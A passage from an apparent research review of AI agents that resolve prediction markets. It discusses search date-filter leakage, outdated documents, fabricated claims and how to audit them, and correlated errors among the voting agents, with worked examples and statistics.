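Kota's cutoff is one day after the resolution date. Counted from the 31 May deadline, it would have allowed Strategy's filing of 1 June, which came on the last day allowed. If the company had filed on 3 June, the filter would have removed the only document that proved the sale.

Kota's first reason for the filter is that it reproduces the information available when the market settled, which makes the comparison with Kalshi's decision fair. The second is that it prevents contamination from training data, but filtering search results cannot change what a model learned in training. A resolver in actual use has little need for the filter. Its task is to find out what happened, and a report from a week later is legitimate evidence, often better than the first news. Only the event has to fall within the period, unless the contract says otherwise.

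### Date filters that let the answer through

To test a forecaster on past events, researchers give it an old question and try to hide everything published since. Many do this with a search engine's date filter, but a page that first appeared before the cutoff can pass the filter even if someone has since added the outcome to it.

El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, measured how often date-filtered searches return pages with information from after the cutoff date. They took resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, set each cutoff to the day the question opened, and collected roughly 100 pages per question. A language model then scored each page from 0 (no useful information from after the cutoff) to 4 (directly reveals the answer).

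| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 393 | 389 |
| Pages with any information from after the cutoff | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with at least one page scoring 3 or 4 | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with at least one page scoring 4 | 41.0% | 54.8% |

The model's scores matched human scores exactly on 76% of 134 pages, with scores of 0 and 1 treated as the same, and most disagreements were by one step. The question-level rates also depend on the large number of pages collected, so a system that reads ten would probably encounter fewer leaks.

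The leaks happened in several ways. A database of missile tests dated from 2017, but its owners had kept adding launches through 2023. A 2016 article was unchanged, but a list of related stories beside it mentioned a launch from December 2023, which answered the question. Another page gave 2020 as its last update but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023, so checking the page's date would not have exposed the leak. Omissions could also reveal an answer. A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, so a reader could infer that there had been none by 2024.

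Search rankings can also reveal later events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a search for "October 7", limited to pages from before 2022, that ranked articles about conflict in the Middle East near the top, although the date became associated with that conflict only in 2023. A search for "June 18" with the same limit showed little such bias.

El Lahib and colleagues then tested how much the leaks help, using 93 questions that each had at least one page revealing the answer. With no documents, the model gpt-oss-120b had a Brier score of 0.244, hardly better than the 0.25 it would get by answering 50% every time. With clean pages, it scored 0.242. With only pages rated 3 or 4, its score improved to 0.108. A normal search would mix those pages with many harmless ones, so the gain in a typical evaluation is probably smaller.

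A second filter can check the content of each search result as well as its date. In *OracleProto*, Ma, Ruan and colleagues (2026) had a language model check every result against the cutoff without seeing the question. On 300 questions, four models scored 41 to 45 out of 100 without search, 72 to 73 with search and a date filter alone, and 56 to 61 with the content filter added.

Not all of that drop came from removing leaks. The content filter threw out more than half of the results, including schedules and speculation that a forecaster could fairly have used. It also wrongly removed a page from September 2025 as later than an April 2026 cutoff. In a separate check of results that had passed both filters, 137 of 10,000 still contained facts from after the cutoff. That low rate does not show how many leaks the content filter had removed.

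Even a perfect date filter can let the answer through if the recorded date of the outcome is too late. One of Ma and colleagues' questions asked for the top three drivers at the 2026 Monaco Grand Prix, with a resolution date of 8 June. The system therefore allowed material from 7 June, including a report that named all three drivers. GPT-5.3 Codex found the report in one configuration and was right in all three trials. In another configuration, it answered without searching and was wrong in all three trials.

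Leaks also matter in tests of resolvers that are meant to use only the evidence available at the time, such as Wen and colleagues' test on disputed Polymarket markets. If the evidence had included a page with a later edit, a model could have read UMA's decision instead of reaching its own.

### Old documents and conflicting dates

In ordinary use, a resolver receives old and new pages together and must decide which still apply. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, tested how a single outdated document affects a model that can already give the current answer. They collected 317 reversals in medicine, law, software and platform policy, such as a standard treatment that doctors later abandoned.

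The document overturned 30% of a Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a Qwen model's when the prompt did not tell them to trust it. Those rates rose to 66% and 75% when the prompt told them to follow it. A newer model, GPT-5.5, gave up 74 of 83 correct medical answers in a stress test. A resolver's models usually have no earlier information about the outcome, so an outdated page may mislead them even more easily.

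In a second experiment, Ahmed and colleagues showed four open models the same old guidance twice, once with the current date given as before the guidance lapsed and once with it given as after. Changing the date alone had little effect on the answers. When the prompt also stated when the guidance stopped applying, Qwen's 72-billion-parameter model switched to the right answer in all 50 cases, and Llama's 70-billion-parameter model did so in at least 47. The smaller models improved less. The large models could apply a stated time limit but rarely worked it out from the dates.

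The date of retrieval can mislead a model too. *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) gave models two versions of the same Wikipedia page, each marked with the time of its last edit and its retrieval date. One question asked which team the ice hockey player Jordan Harris was on as of 16 July 2025. The August 2024 version named the Columbus Blue Jackets, and the July 2025 version named the Boston Bruins.

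The fetching dates should make no difference, but when Oh and colleagues swapped them, giving the older version the date in the question and the newer version the day after, the accuracy of five open-weight models fell by 37.6 to 51.4 percentage points. Qwen2.5-72B dropped from 77.1% to 28.3%. Most of the loss remained when the models were told not to choose by fetching date. Reasoning before answering helped one model, Qwen3.5, reducing its loss from 30.1 points to 11.1.

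GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 lost at most 2.3 points in the same test, so the strongest recent models seem largely free of this confusion. Weaker models may be prone to it when they act as resolvers, because their large losses appeared when the fetching dates were near the date in the question, and a resolver usually searches soon after a deadline.

Kota's packets had only one retrieval time, so the agents could not confuse one source's date with another's. But Oh and colleagues also found that showing the same retrieval date for both versions lowered accuracy by 3.5 to 15.2 points compared with showing none, with a clear effect in three of the five models. Leaving the retrieval time out of the prompt would be an easy precaution.

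Models that search for themselves can also miss newer information because they don't open the page. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) tested models on facts that had changed after their training ended. The models often answered from search snippets alone, which was correlated with more outdated answers. The correlation does not prove that opening the pages would have corrected those answers.

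The size of such effects depends heavily on the test. *Temporal Fact Conflicts in LLMs* (2026) repeated two earlier studies of whether supplied text can correct what a model learned in training. One study had found that facts that change over time are harder to correct than fixed ones, while the other had found that they are easier. Each result held up on its own study's data, but not reliably on the other study's data. It would be unwise to expect Ahmed's or Oh's percentages to apply to market questions.

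Ahmed's second experiment suggests a fix that Kota did not try. Software can compare each source's publication date with the period in the question and state the result in words, for example that a page was published before the period and so cannot report what happened in it. All ten sources in the S&P 500 packet would have carried that warning.

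## Fabricated claims and invented readings of the question

In a *fabrication*, an agent asserts a fact, or a reading of the resolution criteria, that its sources do not support. Kota and most of the literature call this hallucination. An agent that makes a timing error, by contrast, has usually read something real and drawn the wrong conclusion from its date.

Suppose a market concerns whether a company will open an office in Oslo by 30 June, and the packet contains an extract from one article reporting that the company signed a lease in May. An agent could fabricate in several ways.

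| Form | What the agent asserts | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | The company signed the lease in July | The article gives May |
| Unsupported addition | The company has hired forty people for the office | The article does not mention hiring |
| False memory | The company opened its Stockholm office a month after signing, so Oslo will have opened too | The agent "remembers" the Stockholm opening from training, but it took a year |
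| Invented criterion | Only an official opening ceremony counts | The criteria contain no such rule |
| False absence | The article gives no opening date | The date is in a paragraph that the agent never saw |

Researchers disagree about whether a claim that is true but unsupported is a hallucination. Kota counts any unsupported claim as one. The financial benchmark *AgenticFinBench* (2026) also requires outside evidence that refutes the claim, and classifies a claim as unverified if nobody can find evidence either way. An agent that correctly remembers a fact missing from its packet has therefore hallucinated by Kota's definition but not by the benchmark's. Kota's definition is more useful for auditing a resolver, because a reader cannot tell a correct memory from a lucky guess.

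Models can also attribute a claim to a source that does not contain it. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) describes an arithmetic problem with a missing price. When the question began "Given that Jones was born in Ohio", a model replied that it could not work out the total. When it began "Given that Jones sells each of them for $3", the model multiplied 14 by $3 and answered $42, which is a fair response to a hypothetical. But in a reading test, models sometimes introduced a figure planted in the question with "The passage states", although the passage gave no such figure. In a debate, the prompt also contains other agents' claims, so one agent's invention could reappear in another's answer as something the sources reported.

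### Whether "Star" appears on the album

Kota's example of fabrication involves a question about Taylor Swift's album *The Life of a Showgirl*. The market would resolve YES if "Star" appeared on the album before 1 January 2026. The criteria set out rules for matching words in the lyrics, although without them the question could refer to a guest performer. The correct answer was YES, but all three agents answered NO.

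One agent took Star to be a performer or contributor, found nobody of that name, and answered NO with a confidence of 0.75. The agent invented this criterion even though its prompt contained the real ones. Correcting the error would not have changed the majority verdict, because the other two agents also answered NO.

Those two understood that the question was about a word, and reported that the lyric sources did not mention it. Kota classes this as fabrication too, because the packet included articles with titles such as "Lyrics Revealed" that covered the lyrics comprehensively. But the agents received only extracts of up to 2,000 characters, roughly the length of one song's lyrics. An article could print the lyrics to every song on the album while its extract contained only a few verses.

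If the word "star" was in the extracts, the two agents misread them and contradicted their sources. If it was not, the type of error depends on what the agents wrote. If they wrote that the supplied text did not mention the word, they were right, and the error was a retrieval gap created when the software cut the pages. If they wrote that the album did not contain the word, the error was a false absence, because they had not seen the whole album. Kota concedes that the models "may not have fully processed" the sources. Searching the saved packet for "star" would show whether the agents were given the word.

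Even with partial extracts, NO was a reasonable guess. If the extracts covered a third of the lyrics and the word occurred once, the chance $d$ that the search would reveal it was one in three. By the earlier formula for silence, a 40% prior probability of YES then falls only to 31%. An agent could justify answering NO with a confidence of about 0.7, but not claiming that the word was absent.

*AbsenceBench* (2025) suggests that models handle absence badly because they can attend to words that are in a text, but a missing passage leaves nothing to attend to. The models it tested are now old, and their task was to notice deletions, which is harder than looking for a given word. A resolver with the full lyrics and the matching rules could answer a question like this one with an ordinary text search instead of a model.

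### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that fabrication begins as ordinary statistical error and survives because tests reward guessing.

The statistical part concerns facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. A model can learn Einstein's from many mentions, but it cannot work out a stranger's birthday from other people's. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model fresh from its first stage of training to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Facts seen once matter because their share is a good estimate of how much the model has not seen at all, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. The bound on the error rate is

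$$\text{err} \ge sr - \frac{2}{|E|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta,$$

where $sr$ is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, $|E|$ is the smallest number of plausible wrong answers to any question, $N$ is the number of training examples, and $\delta$ measures how badly calibrated the model is. A birthday has 364 wrong answers, so the second term is tiny. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, which makes that term 2, and the bound then says nothing. The theorem therefore helps to explain the invented dates and names in an agent's reasoning, but not its wrong verdicts.

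Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but most tests discourage this. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks. Nine graded answers simply as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose announcing a confidence threshold $t$ and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for an error. A model that has probability $q$ of being right then expects

$$q - (1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

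points from answering, which is positive only when $q$ exceeds $t$. For a threshold of 0.75 the deduction is three points. (Kalai and colleagues print two, but their formula gives three.)

This argument about incentives doesn't measure how much fabrication they cause. The training experiment by Yang and colleagues supports it, since a model rewarded only for correct answers declined to answer far less often. Access to a search engine doesn't remove the incentive, because a guess can still earn a reward when the search finds nothing conclusive.

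Models seem to guess most when a subject is real but obscure. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) asked models about artworks and research papers, some little known and others made up. The models declined to answer more often when the work was made up. Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure work leaves a few traces in the training data, enough to prompt a guess. Minor events on prediction markets may leave similar traces.

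Kota's agents could not decline to answer, so they had to guess when the evidence was unclear. An agent could guess without fabricating anything, by choosing NO and explaining that the evidence was thin. But each agent also had to justify its answer from the sources, and "the sources do not mention it" is an easy justification to write. Letting agents abstain would relieve the pressure to justify a guess.

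It would not stop all fabrication, because models also embellish when they have the answer. In Mohammadi's pilot, before they were told to stay within the notes, both models added an unsupported claim to about a quarter of the parts that the notes did cover.

### False memories and forecasting errors

A false memory can be hard to spot because much of it may be right. Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026), in *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, give the example of a model that knew Anna Sawai had won best drama actress at the 76th Emmy Awards but dated the ceremony to 22 September instead of 15 September. If a contract had required the win by 20 September, a resolver relying on that memory would have wrongly answered NO.

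Bhaskara and colleagues tested whether such memories are associated with worse forecasts. They collected 1,300 Polymarket markets that had closed in 2023 or 2024 and 1,350 open ones due to close from September 2026 onwards. They asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 about each closed market, without letting them search. The instructions were to name the outcome and give details if the model truly remembered the event, and otherwise to say that it did not and estimate a probability.

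A wrong outcome scored 0, a right outcome with errors in the details scored 0.5, and a fully correct memory scored 1. Another model with web search checked the details. When the models named an outcome, they scored about 0.9 on average.

For each market whose error they wanted to explain, the researchers then found the ten closed markets with the most similar wording. They compared a model's error on the market with the share of those ten that the model had remembered correctly, partly correctly, wrongly or not at all. Each wrong memory in place of a partly correct one was associated with a 0.020 increase in squared error. Each missing memory in place of a partly correct one was associated with a 0.007 increase, an estimate only just distinguishable from zero. The models' average squared error on closed markets was about 0.10, so a few false memories of similar events are associated with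 a substantial loss of accuracy.

Bhaskara and colleagues conclude that false recall does more damage than missing knowledge. They describe this recall as "confident", which is too strong, because they counted every wrongly remembered outcome and their plot shows that the models gave only intermediate confidence in those cases.

The word "forecast" is also doubtful. According to the appendix, the main analysis used 4,897 pairs of a model and a market that had already resolved, and the breakdown by type of memory appears to use resolved markets too. That would mean a model with false memories of some past events also tends to be wrong about similar past events. Open markets had no outcomes yet, so the researchers measured how far the model's probability was from the market price. Better memory of similar markets went with a smaller squared distance, but a second measure, log loss, showed no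 clear relationship. The study is also observational, so gaps in training data could cause both the bad memories and the bad estimates.

Resolution differs from this setting because the agent has evidence to read. An agent with no memory of similar events loses nothing if its packet contains the answer. An agent will rarely remember the outcome itself, but it may remember who held an office, when a ceremony usually takes place or how a similar contract was worded, and use that memory to fill a gap. Evidence does not always override such memories. When given an outdated document, for example, the Llama and Qwen models that Ahmed and colleagues tested kept most of their remembered answers unless the prompt told them to trust the document. Those answers were correct, but a model cannot identify its false memories on its own. Nobody seems to have tested whether false memories of similar events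 make a resolver worse than no memories at all.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

Kota gives one example of fabrication and no count, so nobody knows how many of the wrong verdicts it caused. The usual way to count is to split an answer into separate claims, compare each with the evidence, and divide the number of unsupported claims by the total. An agent that took Star for a performer might have written an explanation that splits like this:

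| Claim | Compare it with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The market asks whether a performer called Star is on the album | The criteria | Contradicted, because they concern words in the lyrics |
| No source lists a performer called Star | Every extract in the packet | Supported, if none does |
| The market therefore resolves NO | The two claims above | A conclusion that fails with the first claim |

A checker has to compare the explanation with the criteria as well as the articles, because a comparison with the articles alone would find nothing wrong. To check a claim that something is absent, it has to read the whole packet, since no single passage can support that claim. The checker must also use the extracts that the agent saw, or it will confuse a fabrication with a retrieval gap.

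Several studies from 2026 apply this method to systems that search the web and write long answers. Zhan, Fan and colleagues, in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, checked six research agents on 100 tasks. When a cited document did not support a claim, their program checked every other document the agent had retrieved. They called the claim a misattribution if one of those documents supported it and a fabrication if none did. Fan and colleagues had models answer questions on law, research, medicine and programming over three turns. They compared claims with the full text of the cited sources, except in programming, where they judged whole answers. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, in *DeepFact*, had specialists check research reports in their own fields. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* audits Reddit's AI search with two automatic checkers.

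| Study | What it checked | Share with a problem | How reliable the check was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues | Six research agents | 9.8–15.1% fabricated, 7.5–21.4% misattributed | 95.2% accurate on general claims (FEVER), 87.3% on scientific ones |
| Fan and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, both with search | 30.2% and 38.2% | Agreed with people on 87.9% of judgements about content |
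| Huang and colleagues | Research reports | 27.0% unsupported | Experts 90.9% accurate on hidden test claims after several rounds |
| *The Wisdom of the Loudest* | Reddit's AI search | 28.8% by one checker, 11.0% by the other | Both checkers flagged only 8.7% |

These rates are probably higher than a resolver's would be. Zhan and colleagues kept the tasks on which two trial agents had hallucinated most, and added 25 questions that had no answer. Huang and colleagues sampled important and risky claims. Fan and colleagues chose subjects that depend on obscure details.

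Fan and colleagues also found that search fixes bad references better than it fixes claims that the cited source does not support. On the research questions, search cut the share of Claude Opus 4.5's claims with a bad reference from 39% to 7%, but the cited source still did not support the content of 30% of its claims. In one example, a model cited a real benchmark, SimpleQA, and wrote that it covers "time-sensitive knowledge", although the SimpleQA paper requires answers that do not change over time.

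Zhan and colleagues' test of research agents, which included 25 answerable and 25 unanswerable questions, shows how hard it is to stop agents from guessing. Gemini's agent recognised none of the unanswerable questions. Salesforce's recognised 80% of them but got none of the answerable ones right, so it was mostly declining to answer. OpenAI's scored 28% on both sets.

### Errors by the checkers

When most claims are sound, even a fairly accurate checker can badly inflate the rate of fabrication. Let $r$ be the true share of unsupported claims and $a$ the checker's accuracy, and assume that it is equally accurate on supported and unsupported claims. The share it flags is

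$$ra + (1-r)(1-a).$$

If 10% of claims are unsupported and the checker is 87.3% accurate, it flags about 20% of all claims. It would flag 12.7% even if every claim were supported, which is within the range of fabrication rates that Zhan and colleagues report. If their checker did no better on web research than on scientific claims, its mistakes could account for much of the fabrication it found. At the 95.2% accuracy it reached on general claims, a measured rate of 12% would correspond to a true rate of about 8%. Their second search through the documents should remove some false alarms, which makes the higher accuracy a better guide, but the uncertainty is large.

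The measured rate of fabrication can depend more on the checker than on the system being tested. When two checkers assessed the same 2,000 Reddit claims, one flagged more than twice as many as the other. Both found the highest rate in finance, so such tools may be better at comparing subjects than at estimating how much a system fabricates.

Checkers that read only search snippets do particularly badly. In Huang and colleagues' test, four of them were right on 52.5–58.5% of claims, below the roughly 60% they would have scored by calling every claim supported. They tend to mark a claim unsupported when the search misses the relevant passage, so they mistake a failed search for a fabrication. Huang and colleagues' own checker, which reads whole documents and asks follow-up questions, was right on 83.4% of claims with GPT-4.1 and 87.2% with GPT-5. The GPT-4.1 version cost $1.16 per claim.

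Human experts were also unreliable. Working alone, they judged 60.8% of the hidden test claims correctly. About four in five of the claims contained a planted error, so an expert who rejected every claim would have scored about 80%. The experts evidently accepted many false claims that sounded right. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% when they reviewed verdicts and evidence from increasingly strong checkers.

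A resolver should be easier to check because its packet is short and fixed, and simple programs can do some of the checks exactly. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that 13.3% of the web addresses cited by Gemini's research agent were made up, compared with 3.5% for OpenAI's. A resolver's software can compare every cited address with the ten in the packet, confirm that a quoted sentence occurs in the extract, and search the text for a word that an agent calls absent. These checks would not catch an agent that quotes its sources accurately but misreads Star as a performer. Catching that error requires the agent to restate the question in its own words, and a person or another model to compare the restatement with the criteria.

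## Correlated misreading: agents wrong together without talking

A *correlated misreading*, which Kota calls shared bias, occurs when several agents independently misread the same evidence in the same way. Suppose a market asks whether a new bridge will open to traffic by 30 June. The packet contains a news report that builders finished the bridge in May and a city notice that traffic will start on 8 July. Three agents, working separately, take "finished" to mean "open", overlook the notice and answer YES. Because their answers agree, comparing them does not reveal the error.

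Other causes can produce the same three wrong answers. If the search missed the city notice, all three agents would lack the same evidence, and YES would be a reasonable guess. If the packet contained two reports with different opening dates, the question would be hard, and all three guesses could be wrong. The market could also have paid out on the wrong outcome, which would make the answer key wrong rather than the agents. The scores look the same in every case, so someone has to find the misread evidence in the packet before calling a shared error a misreading.

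### Was the Medicaid question a misreading?

Kota's example of shared bias is a market on Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. It would resolve YES if the first budget reconciliation bill to become law before 1 January 2027 cut at least $800 billion from the programme. (Reconciliation is a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority.) The packet's sources put the cuts in the House bill at about $625 billion and indicated that the Senate bill would cut over $200 billion more, which implies about $825 billion. All three agents found these figures. They all answered NO because no source said that a bill had become law, but the market resolved YES.

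A bill had in fact become law. According to Georgetown CCF's *Medicaid, CHIP, and Affordable Care Act Marketplace Cuts and Other Health Provisions* (2025), the Senate passed it 51 to 50 on 1 July 2025, the House passed it on 3 July, and President Trump signed it on 4 July. The Congressional Budget Office's final estimate put the cuts to Medicaid and a smaller programme for children at $990 billion over ten years. KFF's *Allocating CBO’s Estimates of Federal Medicaid Spending Reductions Across the States* subtracts $79 billion for interactions between provisions, which leaves $911 billion, still well above the threshold.

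The contract required both a large enough cut and a bill that became law, but the sources in the packet covered only the size of the cut. This fits Kota's own definition of a retrieval failure well, although Kota argues that the packet contained the relevant evidence and that the agents shared an overly conservative way of reading it. The agents were right to look for proof of enactment, which one more page would have supplied. The Congressional Research Service's *Health Provisions in P.L. 119-21, the FY2025 Reconciliation Law* (2025), for example, gives the date of enactment in the first sentence of its summary.

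The agents' reasoning was still flawed. If no reconciliation bill had become law, the contract could still have run until 2027, so the right answer would have been "too early", not NO. The agents were not given that option, but they may have missed a clue. The market could settle before 2027 only if a reconciliation bill had become law, since until then there was no first bill to measure. Nel's benchmark, published in 2025, already listed the market as resolved, and Kota's prompt gave each agent a resolution date. If that was the date the market actually closed, it implied that a bill had passed. The only open question was then the size of the cut, and the evidence on that favoured YES.

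The Medicaid error therefore looks mainly like a retrieval gap, combined with a shared habit of answering NO when confirmation is missing. This could be tested by adding a sentence to the saved packet saying that the president signed the bill on 4 July 2025, then running the agents again. If they switched to YES, the missing page was the cause, but if they still answered NO, they were misreading the evidence. Without such a test, Kota's study has plenty of evidence that the agents were wrong together but no clear example of a correlated misreading.

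### Four measures of shared error

Researchers measure shared error in several easily confused ways. The right-hand column shows the values from Kota's study, for DeepSeek and Llama unless otherwise noted.

| Measure | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation | How far two agents tend to be wrong on the same questions. It is at most 1, and 0 means no linear relation | 0.689 |
| Conditional error rate | The chance that agent B is wrong, given that agent A is wrong | 77.0% for Llama when DeepSeek is wrong, 72.2% for DeepSeek when Llama is wrong |
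| Agreement when both are wrong | Among questions that both agents miss, the share on which they give the same wrong answer | Always 100% on yes-or-no questions |
| All-wrong rate | The share of questions on which every agent is wrong | 9.6% for all three agents |

A short derivation connects the error correlation with the conditional error rate. Let $E_1$ be 1 when the first agent is wrong and 0 when it is right, and define $E_2$ in the same way for the second agent. The average of $E_1$ is the first agent's error rate $p_1$, and its variance is $p_1(1-p_1)$. The product $E_1E_2$ equals 1 only when both agents are wrong, so its average is the joint error rate. The correlation is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations:

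$$r=\frac{P(\text{both wrong})-p_1p_2}{\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}}.$$

Rearranging gives

$$P(\text{both wrong})=p_1p_2+r\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

The term $p_1p_2$ is the overlap that independent errors would produce by chance. The other term is the additional overlap from correlation.

In Kota's study, DeepSeek was wrong on 17.6% of questions and Llama on 18.8%, and their errors had a correlation of 0.689. If the errors were independent, both models would be wrong on 3.3% of questions. The correlation adds 10.2 points, so both were wrong on 13.5%, or 161 questions. Kota reports that Llama was also wrong on 77% of the questions DeepSeek got wrong. DeepSeek was wrong on 72% of the questions Llama got wrong, a lower share only because Llama made more errors in total.

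The direction of a conditional rate is easy to get wrong. Kota's text gives 63.3% as the chance that the OpenAI model is wrong when Llama is. According to the table in the same paper, that chance works out to 59.6%, and 63.3% is the chance that Llama is wrong when the OpenAI model is.

### 114 unanimous errors

Kota's published figures imply that all three agents were wrong on 9.6% of the 1,189 questions, though Kota does not report this rate. The agents agreed on 978 questions, and 88.34% of those answers were right, which leaves 114 unanimous errors. If each agent had erred independently at its own rate, all three would have been wrong on about 0.6% of questions, or roughly seven.

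The three correlations also give the number of questions that each pair of agents missed. Subtracting the 114 from these counts gives a full breakdown, which Kota does not include.

| Agents that were wrong | Questions |
|---|---|
| None | 864 |
| OpenAI model only | 54 |
| Llama only | 43 |
| DeepSeek only | 25 |
| DeepSeek and Llama | 47 |
| DeepSeek and the OpenAI model | 23 |
| Llama and the OpenAI model | 19 |
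| All three | 114 |

The first four rows add up to 986, the number of questions the majority vote got right, so the published figures are consistent. More than half of each agent's errors were also made by both of the others.

The baseline of seven is too low because it assumes that every question is equally hard. Suppose that a third of the questions are so unclear that each agent guesses independently, with a 50% chance of being wrong, and that agents are wrong on only 2% of the rest. The overall error rate is then 18%, as in Kota's study. The agents share only the questions, but their errors have a correlation of about 0.35, and all three are wrong on about 50 of the 1,189 questions.

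In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems and counted how often two programs failed the same tests. Their baseline assumes that all tests are equally easy to fail, so they analysed ordinary tests and edge cases separately to keep the hardest tests from dominating the result. Programs from different models still failed together far more often than the baseline predicts.

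Differences between subjects explain very little of the correlation in Kota's study. If every agent had the majority vote's error rate in each of the 16 subjects, and the agents' errors were otherwise independent, the correlation would be about 0.07. Question difficulty probably varies much more within a subject than between subjects, so it could still explain the correlation.

Guessing on hard questions can explain only some of the shared errors. On a yes-or-no question, an agent with no idea of the answer can still be right half the time. If the agents made only unlucky guesses and occasional slips, independently of one another, none would have more than a 50% chance of being wrong on any question, so agent B would be wrong on at most half of the questions that agent A missed. In Kota's study, the actual figures range from 60% to 77%. By the same argument, all three agents should have been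 wrong on at most about 52 questions, but they were wrong on 114.

On many questions, then, something must have led the agents towards the wrong answer. The cause could have been a missing page, a shared habit, a misreading or a mistaken payout, and the counts do not distinguish between these causes. The 114 errors are also not independent, because many markets supplied more than one row, with the same evidence behind each. The voting system got every row wrong in 39 of the 486 markets that appear more than once.

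### Why pairwise correlations do not determine the all-wrong rate

Most studies of shared error report correlations between pairs of models. Josef Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, points out that two groups of three or more models can have identical error rates and pairwise correlations but differ in how often all their models are wrong on the same question.

Kota's figures show how this is possible. With the same three error rates and the same three correlations, the number of unanimous errors could have been anywhere from 89 to 133. At 89, DeepSeek would never have been the only agent that was wrong. At 133, Llama and the OpenAI model would never have been wrong together while DeepSeek was right. Only the count of unanimous answers shows that the true number was 114.

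The difference grows with the number of models. Chen describes a simple model in which a share $\pi$ of questions defeats everyone, while on the rest each of $m$ models is wrong independently with probability $a$. The all-wrong rate is then

$$\beta(m)=\pi+(1-\pi)\,a^m.$$

Adding language models shrinks the second term toward zero but leaves $\pi$ unchanged. The usual statistical models that estimate joint failure from pairwise correlations have no such floor, so they predict that a large enough group will almost never fail together.

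To see whether real models have a floor, Chen tested 67 language models from 21 providers on competition mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the 330 problems that every model had attempted (5.2%, with a 95% interval from 3.0% to 8.1%). A statistical model with a single common factor, fitted to the pairwise correlations, predicted 2.1%, and one that used each pair's own correlation predicted 2.3%. When Chen drew smaller groups from the 67, the predictions were accurate for pairs but became steadily worse as the groups grew. Seventeen problems is a small number, but the same pattern appeared in a set of harder mathematics problems and in a set of programming problems.

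The form of the question also matters. Chen gave models 79 graduate-level science questions, once with multiple-choice options and once without. With the options, each question was answered correctly by at least one model. Without them, all the models got the same 10 questions wrong. In a large group, some model will usually pick the right option by luck, and this should be even more likely when the only options are YES and NO. It is therefore striking that all the agents in Kota were wrong on 9.6% of yes-or-no questions, although there were only three agents, and a larger group would probably have made some lucky guesses.

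### Do models from different companies make different mistakes?

An obvious remedy for shared error is to choose agents from different companies, as Kota did. The evidence suggests that this helps a little.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared answers from over 350 models, most of them on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they considered only the questions both got wrong and measured how often the two chose the same wrong option. This restriction largely removes the effect of question difficulty.

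| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Agreement expected by chance | Actual average agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 33% | 60% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 12.7% | 42.3% |

The chance figures assume that all wrong options are equally tempting. But question writers often include one meant to catch people out, and unrelated students would also converge on it. So some of the excess agreement comes from the questions rather than from anything the models share.

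In Kim and colleagues' regression on the HELM data, coming from the same company was associated with only 2.2 percentage points more agreement between two models. Higher accuracy was associated with a larger increase. The regression predicts about 60% agreement for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and about 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate. On Hugging Face, sharing a company was associated with 6.6 points more agreement, and sharing a base architecture with 7.6. One pair on HELM, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions both missed, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two models.

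*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that the mistakes of more capable models, though fewer, are more similar. It grouped 130 models by performance and compared each only with models from other developers, so copying among one company's models could not explain the result.

In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) examined how much mixing model families helps in practice. They had 15 open-weight models from five families judge whether claims were true, and called it *false agreement* when two models accepted the same false claim. To compare families, they used *probes*, simple classifiers trained to read a true-or-false verdict from a model's internal activity.

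With one type of probe, the average error correlation was 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for mixed pairs, but false agreement was only slightly lower in mixed pairs, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. With another type of probe, the correlation was 0.42 for same-family pairs and 0.35 for mixed pairs, but false agreement was slightly higher in mixed pairs, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. It was higher because two families had only one model each, and these less accurate models could appear only in mixed pairs. When Gorbett and colleagues left them out, false agreement with this type of probe was 8.4% for both kinds of pair.

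The formula for joint error explains why the gain is so small. Two agents that are each wrong 18% of the time, with a correlation of 0.6, are both wrong on 12.1% of questions. Lowering the correlation to 0.5 reduces this to 10.6%, while keeping the correlation at 0.6 and lowering both error rates to 12% reduces it to 7.8%. A less accurate model from another company may therefore add more shared errors than its independence removes. False agreement between individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29% in Gorbett and colleagues' data, so measuring a particular pair is a much better guide than checking who made the models.

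Other studies also find small or uncertain effects of model family. Chen reports an average correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.46 across them on a mixed set of questions, and 0.40 and 0.38 on a harder set. Kota suggests that DeepSeek and Llama had the highest correlation of the three pairs because open models may share training data or architecture, but three pairs are too few to test this explanation.

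### Finding shared errors without an answer key

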